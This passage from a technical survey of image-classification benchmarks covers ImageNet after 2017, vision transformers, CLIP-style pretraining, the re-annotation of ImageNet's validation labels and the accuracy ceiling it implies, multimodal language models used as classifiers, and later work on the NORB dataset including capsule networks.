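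The scoring rule rewards remembering many category names more than making sensible guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". A classifier succeeds if it guesses this breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan. It fails if it guesses two other schnauzer breeds, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, although all five are reasonable guesses for a dog sitting in a street. A person who recognises a dog but doesn't know its breed gets no credit.

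*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that part of the models' accuracy seemed to depend on peculiarities of the ImageNet photographs that people do not notice, and this accuracy may not carry over to other pictures. However, the more accurate models also made more human-like mistakes, which is encouraging for the benchmark.

Unusual viewpoints remain difficult for networks with good ImageNet scores. In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) made images from 2,618 three-dimensional computer models of objects in ImageNet categories, varying the camera, lighting and background independently. They tested 20 networks, including AlexNet, the Oxford networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet. Camera distance and elevation caused most failures, regardless of a network's ImageNet accuracy. A 50-layer ResNet could recognise all but 14 of the objects under some combination of settings,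 so the objects themselves were not the problem. NORB had varied elevation systematically in 2004, but ImageNet's photographs show objects mainly from the angles photographers choose.

### The end of the contest

ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017) announced that the July 2017 workshop would mark the last of the competitions and would turn to unanswered questions, including robot vision. On the day of the workshop, ImageNet (2017) handed the challenges over to Kaggle, a website that hosts data competitions. Park and colleagues counted 115 entries in 2017, down from 172 in 2016.

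Low error rates are a plausible reason for ending the contest, though the organisers' announcements do not give them as the reason. Only 0.7 percentage points separated the top four teams in 2017, and better recognition could not have fixed some of the remaining errors. In Karpathy's sample, 24 of GoogLeNet's errors involved several objects with no clear main one, and about 5 images had wrong labels. Together these make up about 1.9% of the sample, close to the winning error rate in 2017. Later networks probably guessed the intended object more often than GoogLeNet did, so the share of errors that better recognition could not fix is uncertain, but there was little room left for a contest based on top-5 error.

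The other tasks had more room for improvement. In object detection, a program has to find every object from 200 categories in a picture and draw a box around each. Programs are scored by average precision, which reaches 100% only when a program finds every object without false alarms. The best score rose from 66% in 2016 to 73% in 2017.

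## What the last points on ImageNet measure, 2018 to 2026

After the last ImageNet competition in 2017, researchers kept using its photographs to compare classifiers. They now tested classifiers on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public, and usually reported top-1 accuracy instead of top-5 error. In the versions that Galella and colleagues tested, AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is 56.5%, GoogLeNet's is 69.8% and a 50-layer ResNet's is 76.1%. By 2023 the best published accuracy was about 91%. In 2026 a team in Prague re-annotated the validation images and found about 12% of the original labels wrong, so a classifier has to reproduce some of those mistakes to score much higher.

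### The vision transformer

In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google adapted the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, to pictures. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes them the way a language model processes words. A 224×224 colour photograph gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. Each patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which the network multiplies by learned weights to get the patch's vector. It then adds another learned vector that encodes the patch's position, because the rest of the network has no other information about the order of the patches.

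The central operation is attention, which updates each patch's vector using all the others. From the vector of patch $i$ the network computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each with its own weights. The updated vector is

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. If patch $i$ shows part of a wheel, and its query matches the keys of the patches with the other wheel and the bonnet, those patches get most of the weight and $z_i$ becomes mainly a mixture of their values. A small network then processes each patch's vector separately. Shortcuts like those in ResNet add the input of each step back to its output. After a dozen or more such layers, a final layer computes the 1,000 category scores.

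A 3×3 convolution combines only neighbouring positions, so a convolutional network needs many layers before a single value depends on opposite edges of the picture. Attention can connect any two patches in the first layer. Larger pictures need more computation because the number of attention weights grows with the square of the number of patches. An attention step has about 38,000 weights with 196 patches, and about a million with the 1,024 patches that some recent models use.

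The transformer also has fewer assumptions about images built into its design, so it has to learn from examples much of the tolerance to position that a convolutional network gets from shared filters. Nair and Hinton's deep belief net had the same disadvantage on NORB. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their network did slightly worse than comparable ResNets when trained on ImageNet alone, and better when first trained on about 300 million photographs from JFT, a private Google collection.

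Better training methods have since removed most of the handicap. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% top-1 accuracy for a vision transformer trained from scratch on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. The best earlier figures under that restriction were 85.4% for a vision transformer and 85.5% for a convolutional network. Changing the type of network therefore changes accuracy by about half a point. Pretraining on other data accounts for most of the remaining gain, up to an accuracy of 91%.

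### Pretraining on web images and captions

Labelling photographs by hand is slow, but the web has billions with some text attached. In 2018 Dhruv Mahajan and colleagues at Facebook pretrained a convolutional network on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, using the users' hashtags as labels. They then fine-tuned it, continuing the training on ImageNet's images and labels, and it reached 85.4% accuracy.

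OpenAI's CLIP (2021) used whole captions from 400 million image-text pairs. One network turns the image into a vector $x$ and another turns the caption into a vector $y$. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training minimises

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

and the same expression with images and captions swapped. The number $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest matches count. The loss is small when each image's vector is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch.

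A model trained this way can classify photographs without any ImageNet labels, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The program writes each of the 1,000 category names into a phrase such as "a photo of a strawberry", turns the phrases and the image into vectors, and picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's. CLIP reached 76.2%, about the same as the 50-layer ResNet, which had learned from 1.28 million hand-checked labels.

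*CoCa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added a second objective, writing the caption word by word. The model reached 86.3% zero-shot, 90.6% with a classifier trained on top of its frozen image network, and 91.0% with the image network fine-tuned as well.

The next record came from a different training rule. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, ran a computer search over small programs that update a network's weights. The search began with a standard rule, made random changes, kept the versions that trained small networks best, and took about 3,000 days of computing on one chip. The simplified result, Lion, changes each weight $w$ by

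$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\big(\operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m + 0.1\,g) + \lambda w\big)$$

where $g$ is the correction from backpropagation, $m$ is a running average of earlier corrections, and $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are small constants. Only the sign of the correction matters, so, apart from the $\lambda$ term, every weight moves by the same amount. With Lion in place of the previous rule, an existing Google model called BASIC-L rose from 85.7% to 88.3% zero-shot and from 90.9% to 91.1% after fine-tuning.

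The zero-shot gain of 2.6 points is substantial. The fine-tuned record beat CoCa by 0.1 points (about 50 of the 50,000 photographs), which is less than the standard error of 0.13 points.

### Learning from images alone

Self-supervised training needs no labels or captions. One common method hides most of a picture's patches and trains the network to fill them in, minimising the squared difference between the predicted and real pixels. To fill in the missing part of a dog, the network has to learn something about what dogs look like. *OmniVec* (2023) describes a version that hides 90% of the patches.

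The features of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer with about 7 billion weights, contain enough information for a nearest-neighbour classifier to label most ImageNet images correctly. For each validation image, the Prague team found the 11 training images with the most similar feature vectors and let their labels vote. This reached 86.5% accuracy on the old labels, a slightly inflated figure because the team chose 11 neighbours for scoring best on the validation images. In 2004, LeCun and colleagues had tried nearest neighbour on raw NORB pixels, and it got 18.4% of the toy images wrong with only five categories.

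Researchers also measure such features with a linear probe, in which they freeze the network and train only one linear layer on ImageNet's labels. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a record 89.3% on this test, from a model trained on a company's own large collection and a public set of web images and text. CoCa reached 90.6% with a frozen network, so 89.3% is a record only if CoCa's trained classifier counts as more than a linear layer.

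| What the system learned from | System | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's training photographs only | ViT-5 (2026) | 86.0% |
| Other data, no ImageNet labels | BASIC-L with Lion (2023) | 88.3% |
| Other data, then one linear layer on ImageNet labels | Xray-Visual (2026) | 89.3% |
| Other data, then a trained classifier on frozen features | CoCa (2022) | 90.6% |
| Other data, then fine-tuning of the whole network | BASIC-L with Lion (2023) | 91.1% |

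The table leaves out two higher results, 92.4% and 93.6%, because they are hard to reconcile with the state of the labels.

### New photographs of the same categories

Researchers had compared their designs on the same ImageNet photographs for years, so some of the gains might have come from choosing designs that happened to suit those photographs. Benjamin Recht and three colleagues at Berkeley tested this by collecting new test sets and running existing classifiers on them unchanged. For CIFAR-10.1, they took about 2,000 new images from the pool that had supplied CIFAR-10 and followed the original selection rules. For ImageNetV2, they gathered 10,000 photographs from Flickr, ten per category, and had crowd workers check them much as the ImageNet team had done.

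Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2, but the classifiers stayed in nearly the same order. Recht's team attributed the drop to small differences in how the photographs were selected. The drop almost disappeared on another version of ImageNetV2, made from pictures on which the crowd workers agreed most, which supports this explanation. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that the team did not blame overuse of the old test set because the most recent networks lost less accuracy than the older ones. If designers had been fitting their networks to the old photographs, the most recent networks should have lost the most.

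ObjectNet (2019) deliberately differs from ImageNet by showing objects in positions and places that are rare in web photographs, such as a chair lying on its side or a hammer on a bed. Andrei Barbu and colleagues paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The dataset has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. Classifiers of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. ObjectNet controls viewpoint, as NORB did with a turntable, but uses real household objects instead of green toys.

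Newer models lose much less accuracy on other test sets. According to Chen and colleagues, BASIC-L scored 88.3% zero-shot on ImageNet, 81.2% on ImageNetV2 and 82.9% on ObjectNet, drops of 7.1 and 5.4 points. The model had not trained on ImageNet's labels, so it had less opportunity to learn patterns specific to ImageNet's photographs, and its web data showed objects in far more settings.

Unusual backgrounds still cause large losses of accuracy in ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, cut animals and vehicles out of photographs and pasted them onto eight kinds of background, such as sea, snow and buildings. Li used half of a set of 40 classifiers, with ImageNet accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%, to find the hardest pairing of eight kinds of object with the eight backgrounds, then tested it on classifiers from the other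 half with new photographs. Mean accuracy was 50.3% with random backgrounds and 43.7% with the hardest pairing, where chance is 12.5%.

Two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, caused most of the extra loss. On the first set of photographs, buildings lowered accuracy on airplanes by 51 points compared with a plain grey background, while no background lowered accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. These classifiers evidently use the sky to recognise airplanes. Some classifiers ranked in a different order on the difficult match, but no pair met Li's criterion for a reliable reversal.

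The evidence therefore suggests that ImageNet is more reliable for ranking classifiers than for predicting their accuracy on other images. Freiesleben and Zezulka reach the same conclusion, citing two comparisons. In one, 16 ImageNet networks kept nearly the same order on other image collections. In the other, six training methods that had raised ImageNet scores brought similar gains on ImageNot, a deliberately different collection.

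### Labelling the validation set again

The ImageNet team made the original labels by searching the web for a category name and asking crowd workers to confirm whether each picture showed it. Each label therefore depends on the search term, even if the picture contains several other things or the workers did not know the species.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation images. Seven trained annotators at the Czech Technical University in Prague worked through the categories in related groups, so that they did not have to keep 1,000 names in mind. Before labelling a group, they looked at its photographs and wrote down what each category contained, which was often not what the name suggested. "Tiger cat", for example, contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. The annotators then drew a box around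 each object that a person would notice at once and gave it every label that fitted.

The team found that 33.3% of the images have more than one valid label and 3.8% contain nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. About 12% of the old labels are wrong, including the labels on that 3.8%. One photograph labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. A snake labeled "Saharan horned viper" is a sidewinder, a similar-looking American species, which the annotators confirmed by tracing the picture to a biologist in Utah.

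With several valid labels per image, the team needed a different formula for accuracy. Let $p_i$ be the classifier's answer for image $i$ and $L_i$ the set of new labels. The set $L_i^*$ also includes any category that means the same as one in $L_i$, such as "notebook computer" for "laptop". Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of images in } U \text{ with } p_i \in L_i^*}{\text{number of images in } U}$$

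where $U$ is the set of images with at least one valid label. One photograph has the old label "barbershop", and its new labels also include "television", "vase" and "wall clock". A classifier that answers "wall clock" is wrong on the old labels and right on the new ones. For the snake, the answer "Saharan horned viper" is right on the old labels and wrong on the new ones. If a test consisted of these two images and one with no valid label, the classifier would score 1 out of 2, because the formula drops the third.

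The 12% is far higher than the 2014 estimate by Russakovsky and colleagues, who found about 5 wrong labels among 1,500 test images. They checked only the images that a person or a network had got wrong with five guesses, so they would have missed a wrong label that matched one of the guesses.

The number of labels judged wrong also depends on who checks them. Volkov and colleagues compare their labels with three sets from 2020: ImageNet ReaL, a set by Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues, and the labels from *From ImageNet to Image Classification*. Their counts can be used to calculate how the original labels would score as answers on each new set. The last column gives the score of EVA-02, the vision transformer with the highest ImageNet accuracy in timm, a public library of image classifiers.

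| New labels | Images | Old labels that are wrong | Score of the old labels | Score of EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ReaL (2020) | 50,000 | 15.4% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| Shankar and colleagues (2020) | 20,000 | 4.5% | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) | 10,000 | 18.0% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Prague re-annotation (2026) | 50,000 | 12.1% | 91.4% | 91.4% |

The scores exclude images without a valid label. The share of wrong labels ranges from 4.5% to 18.0%, partly because the teams chose different images and partly because they applied different standards. EVA-02 scores within 1.4 points of the original labels on every set, so it is about as accurate as they are.

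The newer test sets contain errors too. To estimate how many, Volkov and colleagues used two very different models, GPT-5.4 and Google's SigLIP 2, and kept only the images on which both gave the same answer. On ImageNet, 4.74% of these shared answers were wrong according to the new labels. On ImageNetV2, 11.15% of the 6,801 shared answers disagreed with the labels. If the two models are equally reliable on both sets, the difference comes from wrong labels:

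$$(0.1115 - 0.0474) \times 6{,}801 \approx 436$$

That is 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 images. The same calculation gives 436 for ObjectNet, out of the 18,574 images in categories it shares with ImageNet. The team calls these figures lower bounds, but that depends on the assumption. If the photographs in the newer sets are harder, the models will make more shared mistakes, and the formula counts those as label errors. This seems likely for ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects from odd angles. The team made no estimate for CIFAR-10.1.

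### A ceiling near 91.4%

Suppose a program recognises everything perfectly and always gives an answer that the new labels accept. Its score on the old labels is still limited. Of the 48,114 images with at least one valid label, the old label is correct on 28,685 with a single valid label and on 15,279 with several:

$$\frac{28{,}685 + 15{,}279}{48{,}114} = \frac{43{,}964}{48{,}114} \approx 91.4\%$$

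On the other 4,150 images, a correct answer counts as a mistake. Even reaching 91.4% requires luck, because when an image has several valid labels, the program has to guess which one matches the old label. Picking among them at random would give a score of only about 72%.

EVA-02 scores 91.33% on these images with the old labels, about 20 images short of the ceiling, but only 91.38% with the new ones. It therefore makes real mistakes, which are offset in the old score by matches with wrong labels. The minimum number of such matches can be calculated from the team's figures. Among the images whose old label is valid, EVA-02 gives an acceptable answer on at most 42,570, but it matches the old label on about 43,940 images in total. At least 1,370 of its matches are therefore with labels found to be wrong in the re-annotation. That is a third of all the wrong labels on usable images and 2.9 points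 of its score.

The results on images with no valid label support the same conclusion. EVA-02's accuracy on all 50,000 images is 90.73%, which implies that it matches the old label on about 75% of the 1,886 images that supposedly contain nothing from the 1,000 categories. GPT-5.4 matches it on about 40%. Some of these matches are reasonable, because a program that has to choose a category will often pick the closest one, as the original workers did, but that does not easily explain why EVA-02 matches the old label so much more often than GPT-5.4.

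A classifier can learn to reproduce errors in validation labels it has never seen, because the training labels came from the same procedure. For example, the category "black-footed ferret" should contain a rare wild species, but nearly all of its validation photographs show pet ferrets. If the training photographs have the same fault, a network trained on them learns to label pet ferrets as black-footed ferrets, and that answer is scored as correct. Systematic label errors, which repeat across thousands of images, raise a network's measured accuracy more than random ones, which it cannot predict.

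Bridges may be another case. One validation photograph of a suspension bridge is wrongly labelled "pier". For another suspension bridge photograph, which is labelled correctly, EVA-02 and two other leading classifiers trained on ImageNet labels all predict "pier". Nobody has traced these predictions to particular training images, but mislabelled bridges in the training set would produce them.

The clearest test uses the 2,763 images whose single valid label differs from the old one. EVA-02 gets 35.6% of them right on the new labels, and GPT-5.4 gets 46.1%. On the 28,685 images where the old and new labels agree on a single answer, EVA-02 gets 96.9% right and GPT-5.4 gets 80.9%.

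The new labels also contain errors, which affect the comparison. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, had annotators recheck difficult images on which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, disagreed with the new labels. In about half the cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. The group later added a second round of checking to the full re-annotation, in which annotators see anonymous suggestions from language models. These suggestions may have pushed the labels towards answers that GPT-5.4 also gives. They cannot explain the whole effect, because GPT-4o had already beaten EVA-02 on difficult images, by 38.3% to 26.8%, on labels from the first round.

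Accuracy above 91.4% on the old labels is therefore possible, but it requires matching many wrong labels. *OmniVec* reports 92.4% for a model trained on images, video, sound, text and 3D shapes, and *OmniVec2* (2025) reports 93.6% for its successor. On 50,000 images, 93.6% means 46,800 matches, but only 43,964 of the old labels are valid. A model that matched every valid label would still have to match 2,836 of the 6,036 wrong ones. If it missed 3% of the valid labels, as EVA-02 does, it would have to match about 70% of the wrong ones. In another passage, *OmniVec2* reports 89.3% on ImageNet, which is much easier to believe.

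### Multimodal language models as classifiers

GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model that takes images as well as text and answers in words, scores 72.5% on the old labels, below a 50-layer ResNet from 2015. On the new labels it scores 77.6%. Two other multimodal models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, gain 6.1 and 5.4 points from the new labels, while EVA-02 gains only 0.05. These results fit the idea that models never trained to reproduce ImageNet's labels lose more when those labels are wrong.

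Accuracy also depends on which object a model names when an image contains several. A supervised classifier learns which objects ImageNet's labels tend to refer to in cluttered images, while a language model names what seems most important. On 323 images where one of several categories clearly stands out to a person, GPT-5.4 named that category 79.6% of the time and EVA-02 74.3%.

Scores for language models also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question and interpret the answer. Kisel and colleagues tested this on 31,250 images from 625 categories. In one set-up, the model describes the main object freely, and a separate program turns the description into a vector and picks the category with the closest name. In another, the prompt lists all 1,000 categories and the model must choose one. Models sometimes give an answer that is not on the list, as GPT-4o did on 5.3% of the images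 and LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, did on 26.8%. Earlier studies counted such answers as wrong, but the team also tried replacing them with the closest category on the list.

| Model (old labels) | Free answer | Choice from the list | List, with stray answers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 63.9% | 66.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
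| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 43.4% | 52.7% |

No set-up is best for every model, and the choice can change LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by almost 19 points. The program that matches free answers to categories also makes a large difference. With the same answers from Qwen3-VL, accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 68.7% depending on which text model computed the vectors and how the team phrased the category names.

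Language models score much higher on multiple-choice questions, the usual format for testing them, than when they choose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when it chose among the old label and three random categories, 90.7% when the three wrong options were categories that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when it chose from all 1,000. A language model reported to recognise objects with 99% accuracy may therefore be no better at it than one reported at 75%.

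Small details of the request also affected accuracy. Asking LLaVA-OneVision for a category's number instead of its name reduced its accuracy from 42.6% to 7.7%. The same change lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 4 points. Researchers often send several images in one request to save money, which can leak information about the labels if the images are grouped by category. When all ten images in a request came from the same category, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5% to 77.0%, because the models tended to give the whole group one label.

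Information from other test images can distort the scores of ordinary classifiers in the same way. *StableTTA* (2026) gives 89.3% for AlexNet, up from 56.5%, and 96.0% for ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, up from 84.1%, with no further training of either network. The gains come from test-time adaptation, which adjusts a classifier or its predictions during the test, often using other test images. A score of 96.0% would mean matching at least 4,000 wrong labels, so it does not belong in a series of scores for photographs classified one at a time.

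With the best set-up for each model, the new labels reduced GPT-4o's gap to EVA-02 from 13.7 points to 7.7. Part of this reduction came from Kisel and colleagues counting every answer as correct on images without a valid label, about 4% of their sample. The later study excluded such images. It also tested GPT-5.4 only with free answers, the set-up in which GPT-4o had done worst, so 77.6% may understate what GPT-5.4 can recognise.

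Some of the remaining gap is probably real. GPT-5.4 still misclassifies 19% of the images for which the old and new labels agree on a single answer, six times as many as EVA-02. Some of these errors are answers such as "seagull", which has no category of its own and which the matching program has to assign to another one. Others may be mistakes about similar species. However, on 159 photographs of weasels, minks and ferrets that an expert had relabelled, GPT-4o scored 84.3% and EVA-02 scored 80.5%, a difference of six photographs.

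EVA-02's lead also depends on seeing the whole photograph. When Volkov and colleagues cut out each of the 96,051 boxes their annotators had drawn and classified the pieces separately, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 58.0%. Gemma 4's fell from 75.4% to 59.7%, slightly higher than EVA-02's. The test is harsh because many pieces are small and blurred, and EVA-02 had trained on whole photographs. When the team enlarged the pieces to include as much background as possible without showing another labelled object, EVA-02 recovered to 77.8% and Gemma 4 to 65.8%.

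## What became of NORB, 2013 to 2026

After 2012 the large computer-vision groups competed mainly on ImageNet, while smaller teams used NORB to test unusual ideas. On small NORB, the best published error rate fell from 2.53% in 2011 to about 1% in 2019. On jittered-cluttered NORB, further attempts in 2013 and 2014 did not beat the 2.70% error rate that Cireşan and colleagues reached in 2012.

### Dropout and its relatives on the hard version

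Dropout, one of the techniques behind AlexNet, sets the outputs of random units to zero during training. Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, set random weights to zero instead. The team included LeCun, one of NORB's makers, and Matthew Zeiler, whose company won the ImageNet competition that year. If $v$ holds the inputs to a layer, $W$ its weights and $a$ the rectified linear unit, the two methods compute

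$$\text{dropout: } m \star a(Wv) \qquad\qquad \text{DropConnect: } a\big((M \star W)\,v\big)$$

where $m$ and $M$ contain random zeros and ones and $\star$ multiplies matching entries. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 512 units, dropout makes 512 random choices at a time and DropConnect makes 512,000. To classify a new image, the DropConnect network averages over 1,000 random draws of $M$.

For the test on jittered-cluttered NORB, the team trained five networks with each method on two of the ten training files. They shrank the pictures to 48×48 pixels and randomly rotated and resized them. They then combined the predictions of each method's five networks by vote.

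| Method | Average error of one network | Standard deviation | Error of five networks voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.48% | 0.78 points | 3.36% |
| Dropout | 3.96% | 0.16 points | 3.03% |
| DropConnect | 4.14% | 0.06 points | 3.23% |

Wan and colleagues reported that all three methods beat the previous best error rate, 3.57%, which the 2012 committee had achieved when trained on the same two files. None of the three matched the 2.70% that the committee achieved when trained on all ten files.

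It is uncertain whether dropout itself improved accuracy. It lowered the voting error by 0.33 percentage points, or about 190 of the 58,320 test pairs, but a single toy can account for 3.3 points. Dropout more clearly improved consistency, reducing the standard deviation between networks from 0.78 points to 0.16. On a collection of about 600,000 photographs of house numbers, neither method made much difference, which Wan and colleagues attributed to the size of the training set.

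Sajjadi, Seyedhosseini and Tasdizen (2014), in *Disjunctive Normal Networks*, changed the last part of the network instead. An ordinary network ends with layers that add up weighted evidence for each category. Theirs ends with a soft version of a logical formula:

$$f(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{7}\Big(1 - \prod_{j=1}^{7}\sigma_{ij}(x)\Big)$$

Each $\sigma_{ij}$ is a logistic unit, a soft yes-or-no test on the features $x$ with a value between 0 and 1. The product over a group is close to 1 only if all seven tests in the group pass, like a logical "and". The whole expression is close to 1 if at least one group passes, like a logical "or". Each category has one such formula, so one group of tests could come to recognise trucks from the front and another from the side.

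Four of these networks voting together had an error rate of 3.09%, 0.06 percentage points worse than dropout. Single networks averaged 3.60%, better than the 3.96% with dropout. However, Sajjadi and colleagues also trained on randomly shifted crops, which Wan and colleagues had left out because cropping hurt their results on NORB. Nobody tested the logical layer with and without the crops, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the layer.

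### A network with one trained layer

Training by backpropagation takes many passes through the data. *Enhanced Image Classification With a Fast-Learning Shallow Convolutional Neural Network* (McDonnell and Vladusich, 2015) avoids these passes by training only the output layer. Its network for small NORB works in four steps.

1. It shrinks both pictures of a pair to 32×32 pixels and applies 60 fixed filters to each.
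2. It squares the responses, averages them over blocks of 10×10 positions and takes the fourth root.
3. It multiplies the results by fixed weights to get 3,200 sums and squares those. Each row of these weights is the difference between two training examples from different categories, which the program picks at random.
4. It turns the 3,200 numbers into five category scores with the only weights that training adjusts, 16,000 in all.

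Because the last step is linear, a single calculation gives the best weights:

$$W_{\text{out}} = Y A^{\top}\big(AA^{\top} + cI\big)^{-1}$$

Each column of $A$ holds the 3,200 numbers for one training pair, and the matching column of $Y$ has a 1 for the correct category and zeros elsewhere. $I$ is the identity matrix, and the constant $c$ keeps the weights from growing large to fit quirks of the training data. On MNIST, the whole procedure took about four minutes on a four-core desktop computer and reached more than 99.5% accuracy.

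McDonnell and Vladusich reported an error rate of 2.21% on small NORB, which they believed to be the best in the literature. The comparison with the 2.53% of Cireşan and colleagues favors the new method in two ways. McDonnell and Vladusich compared settings by test error and reported the best, while 2.53% is the average of 100 networks, the best of which reached 1.72%. The new method also relied on a small amount of pretraining, because its 60 filters came from the first layer of OverFeat, a network trained on ImageNet's photographs. Filters from other sources did roughly one percentage point worse, which would have put the error above 2.53%.

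### How a capsule network works

Convolutional networks handle small movements by discarding exact positions, for example by keeping only the largest response in each block. The standard objection, which Renzulli (2024) gives in *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks*, is that losing spatial information makes these networks fragile when an object appears in a new pose, and that the same parts arranged differently can make up a different object.

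Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues designed capsule networks to keep this information. A capsule is a group of units that represents one part or one whole object. *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, a 2018 paper by Hinton, Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst, describes a version in which each capsule outputs an activation and a pose. The activation measures how likely it is that the part or object is present. The pose is a 4×4 matrix meant to describe how the part or object lies relative to the viewer. Computer graphics programs use matrices of the same size to place objects in front of a virtual camera.

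Each capsule for a part then votes on the pose of every object that it might belong to. If $M_i$ is the pose of part $i$, its vote for object $j$ is

$$V_{ij} = M_i W_{ij}$$

where training finds the matrix $W_{ij}$. For a wheel and a truck, $W_{ij}$ should encode where a truck lies relative to its wheel. This relation doesn't depend on the camera. If the camera moves, the poses of all the parts change by the same matrix $T$, and every vote changes by it too:

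$$(T M_i)\,W_{ij} = T\,V_{ij}$$

Votes that agreed before the camera moved therefore still agree afterwards. In principle, the network can recognise a truck from an angle at which it has never seen one. However, the training labels contain only categories, so nothing forces the 16 numbers of a pose to describe a real position and orientation, as this argument assumes.

The last step is routing by agreement, in which the network decides which object each part belongs to by looking for clusters of similar votes. It starts by dividing each part equally among the possible objects. For each object $j$, it computes the mean and variance of the votes, weighted by the share $r_{ij}$ of each part that the object currently holds:

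$$\mu_j = \frac{\sum_i r_{ij}V_{ij}}{\sum_i r_{ij}}, \qquad \sigma_j^2 = \frac{\sum_i r_{ij}(V_{ij}-\mu_j)^2}{\sum_i r_{ij}}$$

It then divides the parts again according to how well each vote fits each cluster:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{a_j\,p_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k\,p_{ik}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the height of a bell curve with mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ at the vote $V_{ij}$, and $a_j$ is the activation of object $j$. The full method also gives less weight to parts that are probably absent. The network repeats both calculations a few times.

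Suppose three parts vote on a pose that is a single number instead of a matrix. Their votes for "truck" are 10, 11 and 10, and their votes for "car" are 3, 20 and 9. At first each part belongs half to the truck and half to the car. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the truck votes and 7.0 for the car votes. If both objects have the same activation, the next division assigns between 92% and 96% of each part to the truck. The car loses most of its share of the parts because its votes are scattered, even though their average, 10.7, is close to the truck's 10.3.

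Routing takes a lot of computation because the network has to repeat this clustering for every image. Much of Renzulli's thesis is about reducing the number of capsules to save memory and computation. Heinsen (2019), in *An Algorithm for Routing Capsules in All Domains*, cites findings that capsule networks were hard to scale to large datasets because the software and chips of the time were suited to ordinary network layers. Small NORB was a natural benchmark for capsule networks because it is small and varies viewpoint systematically.

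### Training on some angles and testing on others

Hinton, Sabour and Frosst's network had about 310,000 weights. It misclassified 1.8% of small NORB using one crop of each image pair, and 1.4% when averaging its predictions over several crops. Both error rates were well below the 2.53% of 2011.

The normal test set covers the same angles as the training set, so a low error rate on it doesn't show that capsules handle new viewpoints better. The researchers trained their network and a conventional convolutional network on a third of the azimuths, from 300 degrees round to 40, and tested both on the other two thirds. In a separate experiment they trained on the three lowest elevations and tested on the six higher ones. They stopped training the capsule network when its error on the familiar angles matched the conventional network's, so that better results on new angles wouldn't simply reflect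 better accuracy overall.

| Test images | Conventional network | Capsule network |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar azimuths | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| New azimuths | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Familiar elevations | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| New elevations | 17.8% | 12.3% |

The capsule network made about 30% fewer mistakes than the conventional network on the new angles, which supports a weaker form of the claim. Its error rate still roughly tripled, whereas it would hardly have risen if the poses had worked as the theory describes. Its advantage was 6.5 percentage points for azimuth and 5.5 for elevation, each equal to the views of about one and a half test toys.

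The azimuth experiment also has a weakness, because the toys started in arbitrary positions on the turntable. The range from 300 to 40 degrees may show the front of one truck and the side of another. A network trained on five trucks over that range may have been shown trucks from most sides, so the "new" azimuths are only partly new. Elevation doesn't have this problem, because the camera arm set it in the same way for every toy.

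Later researchers studying capsules kept using this test. Renzulli uses it to compare four capsule designs with each other on familiar and new viewpoints. This comparison can show which design is best, but not whether capsules beat a good conventional network.

### Frequency filters overtake the capsules

Later in 2018, a modified convolutional network beat the matrix capsules on small NORB. *Harmonic Networks* (Ulicny, Krylov and Dahyot, 2018) replaced learned filters with fixed ones from the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform describes a small image patch as a sum of wave patterns. One pattern is flat and measures the patch's average brightness. The others measure slow or rapid changes in brightness from left to right, from top to bottom, or both.

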